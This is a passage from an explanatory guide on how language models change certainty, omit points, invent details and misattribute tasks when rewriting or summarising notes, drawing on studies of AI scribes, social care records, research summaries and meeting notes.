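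The user can then accept the change from "til" to "until" and reject the one from "legal back" to "Legal replies", and everything else stays as the colleague wrote it. The experiments didn't test this request on notes, and a model could still suggest a bad correction, but the user would see it next to the original words. The request is less useful when someone needs full paragraphs. Rewriting a few lines at a time then makes it easier to compare each new sentence with the words it came from.

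## Keeping the writer's degree of certainty

A rewrite can keep all the facts in a colleague's note and still make the colleague sound more certain than they were. For example, changing "nums prob ok" to "the numbers are fine" drops the "probably". In experiments published in June 2026, five models changed how certain a sentence sounded in 30% to 49% of their rewrites, and most of the models raised the certainty more often than they lowered it.

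### What "probably" commits a writer to

A *commitment* is something a sentence binds its writer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as claiming that something is the case, so a colleague who writes "the numbers are fine" is committed to a claim that one bad figure would disprove. "Nums prob ok" allows for a bad figure. Its writer could still be at fault, for example if they had no reason to think the numbers were likely to be right, but a single error wouldn't show that.

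Vullioud, Clément and colleagues suggest in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that expressing confidence commits people to their messages. Someone who sounds sure has more to lose, such as their reputation, if the message turns out to be unreliable, and this gives others a reason to believe it. *Hedged testimony* is about how hedging affects both the evidence a hearer gets and the responsibility a speaker takes on. Dropping "prob" from the note gives the reader what looks like stronger evidence, and may get the colleague blamed if the numbers are wrong.

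A *hedge* is a word such as "probably" or "may" that lowers the certainty of a claim. Verbs can also lower certainty, as "the figures suggest a loss" is weaker than "the figures show a loss". Attributions matter too, because "Dana says the numbers are ok" makes Dana responsible for the judgment and the colleague only for reporting it.

Hedges also differ in strength, so changing "probably ok" to "possibly ok" changes the meaning. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2026) uses an expert-validated ranking of common hedging phrases to give each finding in a report a probability.

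Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, offers a simple test for a strengthened claim, which is to look for a situation that the original allows and the rewrite rules out. If a passage gives a mineral's water content as "roughly 1.5 percent" and an editor changes "roughly" to "exactly", a true value of 1.49 fits the first version but not the second. Nobody has to know the true value to see that the claim has changed. The test works on office notes as well:

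| Kind of commitment | Note | Rewrite | What the rewrite rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | nums prob ok | The numbers are fine. | An error in the numbers |
| Scope | most invoices out | We have sent all the invoices. | An unsent invoice |
| Frequency | client usually late | The client is always late. | A client who is sometimes on time |
| Precision | abt 40 coming | Exactly 40 people are coming. | 38 or 43 people |

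To catch a weakened claim, swap the two texts and look for something that the rewrite allows and the note rules out.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models change the certainty of what they rewrite. They call this *certainty distortion*, a change in how certain a claim sounds after a rewrite that was meant to preserve meaning. If c is the certainty of a text, from 0 to 1, then:

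δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

certainty distortion = share of rewrites in which δ ≠ 0

δ is positive when the rewrite sounds more certain than the source and negative when it sounds less certain. The measure is a share of rewrites, so a slight change counts as much as a large one.

It's hard to score a sentence's certainty reliably. Belem and colleagues tried other researchers' models for this, but the scores barely differed between moderately certain and very certain sentences. One model gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that results "suggested" something, and 0.999 after an edit changed the wording to "strongly support".

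They therefore had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts directly, without telling it which was the original. It chose from five answers, from "clearly A" to "clearly B", with "no clear difference" in the middle. The researchers asked twice, reversing the order of the texts the second time, and counted the pair as unchanged if the two answers picked different texts.

To check this judge, 129 people each compared 20 pairs of texts from a set of 240. They often disagreed, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 mini's answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human judgment, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator. The model therefore matched the average judgment better than one person would, but neither matched it very well. Two people who read a rewritten note may disagree about whether it sounds more certain than the original.

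The judge also gave some false positives. The researchers tested an earlier version of it on 100 pairs designed to be equally certain, and it reported a difference in 13. In nine of those, it rated the second text as more certain. Some of the measured distortion, and possibly some of the tendency towards higher certainty, could therefore be the judge's error.

Similarity scores like those in the previous section wouldn't have solved the problem, because they barely change when a hedge is added. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) compared versions of the statement that Alice has administrator access. Versions with "probably", "might" or "reportedly" scored 0.91 or 0.92 for similarity to the confident original, and a confident paraphrase scored 0.90. By this measure, adding doubt changed the statement no more than rewording it did.

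### How often models changed it

Belem and colleagues tested language models on 397 one-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which they chose for their uncertain wording. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the findings as a *New York Times* journalist might and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty.

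| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | X-ray: paraphrase | X-ray: simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 49.4% |

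When Gemini paraphrased a finding that people's happiness at having a child "may be" strongest the first time, it replaced "may be" with "is". Claude changed "appears to be" to "is" in a finding about why doctors prescribe antibiotics.

On the scientific findings, Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it, while the other four models raised it more often. GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it.

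These averages may understate the risk to a note like "nums prob ok", because the models did worse on hedged sentences. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings and lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

Most of the changes were slight. When the researchers counted only rewrites that the judge called "clearly" more or less certain, the distortion rate in the news rewrites fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Whether a slight change matters depends on how someone will use the sentence. For example, a manager deciding whether to send figures to a client might well take "the numbers look fine" as permission to send them.

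The instructions, which told the models to avoid copying phrases from the source, may have caused some of the distortion in the scientific paraphrases. A model following them might replace a hedge such as "may". Someone tidying up a colleague's notes doesn't need to forbid copying, and could tell the model to keep the hedges.

Shortening a sentence also makes it easy to lose a hedge, and the shorter rewrites did raise certainty more often. But several models raised it in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original length. Turning shorthand into full sentences usually makes a note longer, so a model doesn't need to drop "probably" to save space.

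The researchers also tested whether a model's own assessment of the scientific claims explained the changes it made. They asked each model for its assessment and compared the answers with the changes, but found no meaningful relationship. Models may instead have learned the style of confident news stories, or training on human ratings may have rewarded decisive answers. The experiments didn't distinguish between these explanations.

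Kaliutau also cites *Epistemic erosion* by Nnamdi and colleagues (2026) as showing that models can change the degree of certainty when they summarize or rewrite clinical, legal and scientific text.

### How people compare

People also change the degree of certainty when they write about findings. As a rough comparison, Belem and colleagues used the same judge to assess news sentences that people had written about the scientific findings. It found a change in certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news rewrites.

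This doesn't show that a person would do better than a model given the same request. The human writers may have had more background on the research and different aims, and nobody had asked them to turn one sentence into another. The researchers also used only findings whose news version other people had already rated a close match in content, which probably excluded some of the worst human distortions. A fair test would give people and models the same sentences and instructions, which Belem and colleagues leave to future work.

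Earlier studies suggest that people exaggerate about 30% of scientific findings when they report them in the media. An overstatement may also carry over from one text to the next. Kaliutau cites a 2014 study in which Sumner and colleagues examined news stories about health research that had found only correlations. When a university's press release overstated cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release didn't. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the overstatements in the news. But a manager who forwards a rewritten note, like a journalist working from a press release, may not look at the original.

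Hedges also seem to have become rarer in published writing. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine-learning abstracts after language models became common. This decline fits the idea that models remove hedges, but authors could have changed their style for other reasons, and the study doesn't claim that the same happened in other fields.

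### Repeated paraphrases

Belem and colleagues also tested whether changes in certainty build up over repeated rewrites, as other editing errors can. They had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original.

For the scientific findings, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. For the X-ray sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the original kept rising. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it went from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. The share that sounded less certain hardly changed.

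If every paraphrase had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences that were still unchanged, the total after five would have been about 67%. The actual figure was lower, so some sentences must have been much less likely to change than others. Many of the X-ray sentences were plain statements, such as "the right lung is clear", which can hardly be made more certain.

In one case, "there could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The first change looks harmless, and someone who compared only the last two versions wouldn't know that the original said "could". Writing each new version from the colleague's own note is therefore safer than rewriting the latest version.

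The X-ray sentences contained 4.84 words expressing uncertainty per 100 words, about three times the rate of 1.54 in the scientific findings. Belem and colleagues suggest that this gave the models more doubt to remove with each paraphrase, though they didn't test this explanation directly. The colleague's note about Dana is closer to the X-ray sentences, with one hedge in 20 words and a question mark that also expresses doubt.

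### Larger models and stricter instructions

Larger models helped in some cases. In the news rewrites, distortion fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with the larger Claude Opus 4.7. But when the models paraphrased X-ray sentences, it fell only from 29.1% to 27.4%.

The full version of GPT-5.4 changed the certainty in 46.1% of the news rewrites, slightly more than GPT-5.4 nano did. It raised certainty less often (15.1% compared with 23.2%) but lowered it more often (31.0% compared with 21.1%). The experiments ran between March and May 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

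Turning off the randomness in the models' word choices increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly because the models raised certainty more often.

The researchers then added three instructions to the requests about scientific findings, one after another. The first told the models to preserve the meaning, and the second told them not to invent anything. The third was "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." On average across the models, the three instructions together cut distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites.

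The third instruction also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. With all three instructions, the models raised the writer's certainty in 19.4% of paraphrases and lowered it in 20.7%. Averaged over many paraphrases, the models now had almost no tendency to exaggerate.

Errors in certainty can balance out on average and still leave individual notes wrong. Suppose a model changes one colleague's "prob ok" to "fine" and another's "def ok" to "possibly ok". These errors go in opposite directions, but their harms don't cancel out. The first could lead someone to send a client unchecked figures, and the second could make someone waste a morning checking good ones.

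Even so, the instruction is worth including, because it reduced the number of errors and is easy to add. The user still has to compare each hedge in the note with the rewrite.

### Hedges in medical records

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested models on longer texts. Their benchmark contains 1,200 medical documents, averaging 572 words, in which a program marked 9,184 pairs of a medical condition and the phrase that shows how certain it is. In "possible pneumonia", for example, the condition is pneumonia and the phrase is "possible". They sorted the pairs into five levels:

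1. Certainly absent, as in "no pneumonia"
2. Probably present, as in "likely pneumonia"
3. Possibly present, as in "possible pneumonia"
4. Undetermined, as in "unclear"
5. Something to check, as in "rule out pneumonia"

Doctors often mark the fifth level with a question mark, much as the colleague did in "til legal back?"

Three models summarised the documents for other clinicians and rewrote them in plain language for patients. Du and colleagues first measured how many of the conditions each new text still mentioned. For those conditions, they counted how often the model kept the same level of certainty, stated the condition as definite, made it more certain but not definite, or added doubt. They ran every task with and without an instruction to rely only on the source and keep its hedges.

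| Model | Task | Same level: no instruction | Same level: with instruction | Stated as definite: no instruction | Stated as definite: with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summary | 43.3% | 62.5% | 41.9% | 24.6% |
| | Patient version | 33.6% | 43.4% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 45.6% | 62.5% | 38.1% | 23.6% |
| | Patient version | 39.0% | 46.1% | 42.7% | 37.0% |
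| GPT-OSS-120B | Summary | 44.4% | 56.2% | 37.9% | 29.3% |
| | Patient version | 37.8% | 47.7% | 42.8% | 34.4% |

Without the instruction, the models kept the writer's degree of certainty less than half the time. Their usual error was to remove the doubt altogether. They moved partway towards certainty in 4% to 6% of cases and added doubt in 1% to 2%.

The instruction helped summaries more than versions written for patients. This may be because plain language requires more rewording and because clinicians, unlike patients, expect hedges. Asking a model to put a colleague's notes "in simple terms" could also lead it to drop the colleague's hedges.

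Without the instruction, the models also left out many conditions, mentioning only 33% to 55% of them. A summary has to leave things out, but a model could drop "not final" from a colleague's note in the same way, which would make the numbers seem more certain even if it kept "probably".

Belem and colleagues found far less distortion in whole X-ray reports, where the models changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was in both studies, changed the certainty of 3.4%. But in Du and colleagues' test, it failed to keep the original level of certainty for 57% of the conditions it mentioned in summaries and 66% of those in patient versions.

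Much of this gap probably comes from what the researchers counted. Most sentences in an X-ray report are plain descriptions that are hard to distort, whereas Du and colleagues chose documents with several levels of certainty and scored only the marked phrases. Neither measure is precise. Belem and colleagues had validated their judge on sentences but not on whole documents, and reviewers judged only 82% of a sample of Du and colleagues' markings correct. The improvement from the instruction is better evidence than either overall rate.

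Du and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the level of certainty of 500 phrases directly. It got 78.4% right, although it had kept the level for fewer than half of the conditions in the texts it wrote. It recognised confident denials well and had the most trouble with "possible". Su and Cardie found a similar gap with ambiguous questions, which models could often recognise but rarely asked about.

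A user could ask the model to list the hedges in a note before rewriting it, then check that each one is still there. None of these studies tested that approach. The user should do the checking rather than the model, because Kaliutau found that models often approve rewrites that change a qualifier.

### Writing the certainty separately

Another approach is to put the doubt in a separate label. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested this on notes that AI systems compress and store for later use. Each of the 60 claims had two versions, one with the doubt in brackets after the claim, such as "(unconfirmed)", and one with it in a labelled field, such as "CERTAINTY: unverified". A model then had to compress eight notes into 25 or 12 words.

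Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt 30.3% of the time with labels and 14.4% with brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed remark longer didn't help, so length alone doesn't explain why labels worked better.

Rewriting a short note puts much less pressure on a model than this did. The evidence from office notes is also mixed. In an earlier run with ten office-style claims, labels helped by only 3.7 percentage points, which could be chance. In the larger test, labels helped most with notes about projects.

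Labels may still be useful if a colleague's note is likely to go through a model again. The bracketed guesses recommended earlier are easy for a person to read, but a later summary could drop them. The part about the numbers could instead look like this:

> **Numbers:** OK, not final
> **Certainty:** probable
> **Source:** the colleague or Dana (unconfirmed)

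## Summarising notes, meetings and case records at work

A summary leaves things out, so a model writing one must judge what mattered to the person who wrote the notes. It can get this wrong without writing anything false. For example, a model might shorten the colleague's note about Dana to "The numbers are probably OK, and Friday is possible." Both points are in the note, but the reader no longer knows that the numbers aren't final or that there was a question about holding off on the client, so they may send the client the figures.

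Grice's idea of implicature explains why an omission can mislead. Readers expect a summary to include whatever is important, so if it leaves out a problem, they may infer that there wasn't one.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, similarly distinguishes two stages of writing a medical record. Transcribing a conversation requires fidelity to the spoken words, while turning the transcript into a record requires judgment about what is relevant and what the writer can safely omit. With a colleague's notes, that judgment may depend on facts missing from the notes, such as which of two problems worries the colleague more.

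### Four kinds of error

These invented examples come from the notes of a project meeting:

| Error | Notes | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Sam to ask supplier for a quote | Sam will get a quote from the supplier by Friday. |
| Omission | Supplier offered 10% off if we pay upfront | The supplier offered a 10% discount. |
| Wrong attribution | Priya thinks price too high, Sam doesn't | Sam thinks the price is too high. |
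| Overgeneralisation | 2 of 5 pilot customers couldn't log in | Customers can't log in. |

In a well-known case from December 2024, an Apple feature that summarised iPhone notifications turned BBC News alerts into a false report that Luigi Mangione, who was facing a murder charge, had shot himself. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025.

Someone who compares each sentence of a summary with the notes can catch an invention but may well miss an omission, because the sentence about the discount is true but leaves out a condition. To find the missing condition, they have to look for each point of the notes in the summary. Wrong attribution is also easy to miss, because the opinion about the price is in the notes and would pass a quick check that everything in the summary has a source.

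*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes a checklist for models that grade summaries of conversations, with separate questions about invented content, reversed decisions, wrong attribution, and suggestions presented as firm decisions. The last is the loss of hedges described in the previous section. The researchers relaxed the checklist to allow plausible interpretations, such as what a set of ratings suggests, because human annotators had accepted them. That is reasonable for a general summary, but a plausible interpretation of a colleague's notes can silently replace what the colleague meant.

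### Doctors' notes

Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where doctors use *AI scribes*, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) examined 450 notes that a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote from transcripts, mostly of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different instructions and procedures, each covering 25 consultations.

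Two doctors reviewed every note. They marked a sentence as invented if nothing in the transcript supported it, and marked an omission if the note left out a clinically relevant sentence from the transcript. They counted an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

| | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 191 | 1,712 |
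| Rate | 1.47% of sentences in the notes | 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |

GPT-4 made nine omissions for every invention. The omission rate is only about twice the invention rate because it is measured against the transcripts rather than the notes, and the transcripts were nearly four times as long. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that an invention was more likely than an omission to be major, but there were so many more omissions that the major ones outnumbered the major inventions by more than three to one.

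About 30% of the inventions reversed a relevant fact, for example by denying something confirmed in the conversation. Major inventions were most common in the note's plan for the patient. The nearest equivalent in an office summary is the list of action items, which is often the only part people read.

In one comparison, the model made fewer major errors when its instructions were revised to ask for more detail, require important negative findings, and let it write "unknown" when information was missing. Major inventions fell from four to one across 25 notes, and major omissions fell from 24 to 10.

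GPT-4 did much worse when it first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Compared with writing the note directly, this raised major inventions from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. This may be because a fact left off the list can't easily get back into the note, and a fact on the list has lost the conversation around it. The experiment didn't test that explanation, but it is a reason to summarise a colleague's original notes rather than a model's bullet-point version of them.

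### Comparisons with human note-takers

Asgari and colleagues report that their best results were better than published figures for people. In an earlier study, notes written by clinicians averaged one error and four omissions each. In one of the best GPT-4 experiments, 25 notes contained three inventions (0.12 per note), two of them major, and 54 omissions (2.2 per note), all minor.

This is encouraging, but the two studies may not have counted errors in the same way, and the researchers had repeatedly adjusted their instructions to get these results. Notes that clinicians wrote from the transcripts contained slightly more inventions than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes a product of this kind. They compared the notes with transcripts, not with what the doctors in the consultations meant to record.

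In a larger comparison in 2026, human note-takers got higher quality scores than AI scribes. Ashok Reddy and colleagues tested 11 AI scribes and 18 people on five standardised primary care cases, according to HealthDay's *ACP lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026). Both groups worked from the same recordings, and TechTarget reports that the raters didn't know which notes were written by AI.

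The AI notes scored lower than the human notes in all five cases. The Hospitalist reports that in a case of back pain, the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes scored 20.3. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) lists thoroughness, organisation and usefulness as particular weaknesses.

Some of these errors probably came from mishearing. The recordings included background noise, speakers in face masks and non-native speakers of English, and the programs handled these less consistently than people did. A model that summarises typed notes doesn't have this problem. The raters also scored the general quality of notes about standardised cases, so their scores don't show whether a note recorded what a particular doctor wanted it to.

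A small trial in an outpatient clinic, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, found nearly the opposite. Reviewers scored 18 pairs of notes, each with an AI note and a clinician's note on the same appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes did best on thoroughness and organisation, two of the weaknesses in Reddy's study, but were slightly less accurate (4.67 out of 5 against 4.83).

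The human notes may explain part of the difference. In the clinic, they came from clinicians' ordinary practice, with patients to see and little time to write. Reddy's note-takers worked from recordings, which may have let them concentrate on the notes. A model could therefore write a better note than a busy person and a worse one than a person who has time to do it properly. Two other papers give this idea some support:

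- *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* points out that omissions are already particularly common in existing intensive care records.
- *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison with human scribes, whose job is to take notes for a doctor. Over 710 emergency visits, the AI notes were about as good for adults but worse for children. Doctors also added more text to the AI notes and spent longer on them.

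### When doctors judge notes of their own visits

In a few studies, the doctor who had held the consultation reviewed the notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for two months in 2024 and reviewed 356 of its 7,545 notes. They found omissions in 18% of the notes, invented content in 11.5%, and material that didn't belong in 9.3%. They rated 84% of the errors as mild. The published abstract doesn't name the language model behind the scribe.

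These doctors knew what they had meant, so their judgments are more authoritative than those of an outside reviewer with a transcript. But they reviewed fewer than 5% of the notes, and they relied on memory, which the draft may have influenced. Asgari's reviewers, who went through the transcripts sentence by sentence, found an average of nearly four omissions per note. The tools and consultations were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a doctor reading a finished note doesn't notice, or doesn't mind, many of its omissions.

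In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians who audited their own notes also found that invented details and omissions were infrequent. They considered the scribe safe as long as someone checked each note before submitting it.

*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes two mistakes made by an AI scribe at a Dutch-speaking heart clinic. In one draft, the scribe turned the name of a heart drug, nebivolol, into the Dutch for "patient reports no fun", which nobody is likely to act on. In another, after a patient had talked about having had cancer, it wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy." The cardiologist had given no such advice, but the sentence looks like an ordinary line in a medical note. The clinic also found that doctors spent about 30% less time on documentation per visit, so the scribe was useful even though its drafts needed checking.

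### Social workers' case records

Social workers in Britain use similar tools to write up conversations with families. In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute, published a study of these tools based on 39 interviews. CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company that works on social care, reports that the study covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland.

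Most of the social workers liked the tools. In CELCIS's webinar transcript *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the institute's researcher Oliver Bruff described some who had halved the time they spent producing documents and others who saved two or three minutes here and there. Some could work normal hours for the first time in years. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the webinar that staff in a pilot there had saved up to nine hours a week on average.

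The interviews also revealed serious errors. One record described symptoms of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker noticed and removed them. Other records named the wrong people. Some included details about the weather or a family's pets, which distracted from what the social worker wanted to record, such as a child's distress at their parents' arguments. Even if those details were all true, the record could still give the wrong impression of what mattered in the conversation.

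These social workers had been in the conversations, so they could compare a record with what they had meant to write. But the researchers interviewed social workers, managers and technical experts, not the children and adults the records described. Interviews also can't show how often errors occur. CASCAIDr notes that councils' own evaluations mostly measured efficiency, such as hours saved and assessments completed, and rarely whether the records were right.

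Some people spent so long checking the records that they saved no time, while others skimmed a record for two minutes and pasted it into the council's system. BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for mistakes in these notes.

A careful check of one record may miss a pattern visible only across many. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) describes research in which Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental health problems, compared with men's, when summarising case notes. A social worker who reads one woman's summary doesn't see how the model would have described a man with the same needs. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) makes the same point about small but persistent gender bias.

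Parker, who works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, also accepts that the tools may produce notes at least as good as an overstretched social worker's. That seems quite possible, but she adds that councils have no detailed information about how the tools compare on accuracy or bias.

The public may accept AI notes if a person checks them. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note taking* (2026) reports a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England, who read about a social care assessment. Jed Meers, one of the researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that ratings fell sharply when the description didn't mention anyone checking the AI summary. When a social worker checked it, carers rated the process higher than manual note-taking on transparency, but lower on privacy. The carers were judging an imagined assessment, so their ratings don't show whether the notes would be accurate.

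### Research summaries

Overgeneralisation is easiest to measure in summaries of research, where a paper usually specifies who took part and what happened to them. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of three things:

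- It described a whole category without a number or a word such as "many", as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It put a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

One trial found that certain weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, without mentioning the doses or the 26 weeks.

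The table shows how often summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. Only 20% of the abstracts themselves did.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that told the model to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Across the models, asking for an accurate summary roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. The Claude models did best, and their summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals.

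It's surprising that the request for accuracy backfired, since the instructions to preserve certainty described in the previous section helped. This may be because those instructions specified what to keep, whereas "do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't specify that a qualifier like "in this trial" matters. If so, asking a model to keep every number, date and limit in a colleague's notes would work better than asking it to be accurate. No experiment has compared the two requests directly.

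Peters and Chin-Yee also found that turning off the randomness in the models' word choices cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting increased certainty distortion, so it isn't a reliable way to keep a writer's meaning.

For 100 medical articles, the researchers also compared the models' summaries with summaries that experts had written for a medical publication. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion as the experts' summaries, which didn't differ significantly from the articles in this respect. This is a demanding comparison, because the experts were writing for other specialists and might have generalised less than a press officer would.

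A generalised conclusion isn't always wrong. Other evidence may justify changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain", but Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether it did. They used the original text as the standard and didn't ask its authors what they had meant. A later study, *Generics in science communication* (2026), comes closer to that question by comparing how scientists, laypeople and two leading models interpret general statements about research. It concluded that models may read these statements more broadly than their authors intend. A model might likewise read "clients hate the new form" in an office note as a claim about clients in general when the writer was thinking of three.

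Newer models seem to invent very little when the task is narrow. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers to questions about cancer research papers with experts' answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't invent or distort anything in 75 answers, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in two and GPT-5 Nano in seven. But GPT-5 had 67 omissions and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 68, slightly more than the 64 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

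### Meetings

A meeting summary has to show who agreed to do what, and recent models often get this wrong when they have only the recording. In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) tested two combinations of models, one built around OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the other around Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often they matched a task to the right person.

| Information available | OpenAI models | Gemini models |
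|---|---|---|
| Recording of the meeting | 48.5% | 6.9% |
| Also the models' own output from earlier meetings | 50.4% | 7.1% |
| Also slides, emails and samples of each person's voice | 69.0% | 63.0% |

Gemini recalled 96% of the numbers from the recording alone, so its low scores don't mean that it understood little of the meetings. It probably lacked the information to match voices to names, which the voice samples would have supplied. If so, the problem is like "can do fri", where adding the missing name would help but a better model wouldn't help much. Even with all the extra material, both combinations failed to name the right person for about a third of the tasks.

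The models' own earlier output hardly helped. If a model hasn't identified the speakers in last week's meeting, it can't use its summary of that meeting to work out who is speaking this week.

The meetings in this test were artificial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up organisations with staff, projects and tasks, then wrote conversations from that information. This gave the researchers an exact record of who was responsible for each task, which real meetings rarely have. The record is a kind of authoritative answer, but no real person supplied it. The conversations were fairly realistic, as people picked out the artificial excerpt from a pair 56% of the time, slightly better than chance. All the researchers work for Otter.ai, which makes software for meeting notes.

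Researchers at Cisco, which makes the Webex meeting software, tested how well GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 summarised 114 real meetings, including city council sessions and White House press briefings (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026, *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*). GPT-5.1's summaries were the most complete, scoring 0.886 out of 1. The models didn't differ significantly in accuracy, and the highest average accuracy score was only 0.583.

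That accuracy score is hard to interpret. The researchers scored each summary against a list of topics, points and decisions, most of which other models had extracted from the transcript. Some of the apparent errors in the summaries could therefore be errors in the list.

Zhong and colleagues also report that, over two months, the share of thumbs-up ratings from Webex users rose from about 69% to 81% for notes and from about 78% to 82% for action items. As with the essays people wrote with GPT-4o mini, users' satisfaction is poor evidence that the notes recorded people's decisions correctly.

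Neither study asked the people in a meeting whether the summary recorded what they had meant. Few studies in the other professions did either, apart from those in which doctors or social workers described errors in their own records. A better test would have each participant write down their main points and decisions straight after a meeting, before seeing a summary. Researchers could then compare the summary with those accounts and the transcript. If two participants disagreed about what they had decided, the summary should mention the disagreement.

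### Deciding what to keep

People often disagree about what a summary should include. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, psychologists and physicians gave AI notes similar ratings overall, but the psychologists rated them lower for succinctness. The researchers suggest that psychologists may care more about the patient's story and social circumstances, which a short note can leave out. The study was small, so this explanation is tentative.

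Experts in the same field can disagree too. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), two reviewers rated summaries of research without knowing which AI tool had written them. One gave Claude's summaries an average of 4.32 out of 5 and the other 2.82. Both tended to rate the summaries higher for truth than for insight. One complained that the text didn't answer the original question, which can happen even when a summary has no factual errors.

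Some systems try to solve this by scoring each fact for importance. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), a summary loses points if it leaves out a fact that scored 8 or more out of 10. This should reduce careless omissions, but only if the scores reflect what the colleague cares about. A model might well give "not final" a low score because it is so short, although it could be the main reason the colleague wrote the note.

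The user can help by telling the model what the summary is for:

> Summarise these notes for someone who has to decide whether to send the client the figures. Keep every number, condition, deadline, disagreement and open question. Name the person behind each opinion or task, or write "not stated" if the notes don't name anyone. Then list everything you left out.

None of these studies tested this exact request, although Asgari and colleagues had good results when they let the model mark missing information. If the notes are long, the list of omissions is the most useful part, because the user can check it for anything that would change the decision. If the colleague is available, it's also worth asking which one or two points the summary must keep. Answering takes them less time than reading a finished summary, and the model then doesn't have to infer what mattered most.

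## Checking the rewrite against the notes and with the author

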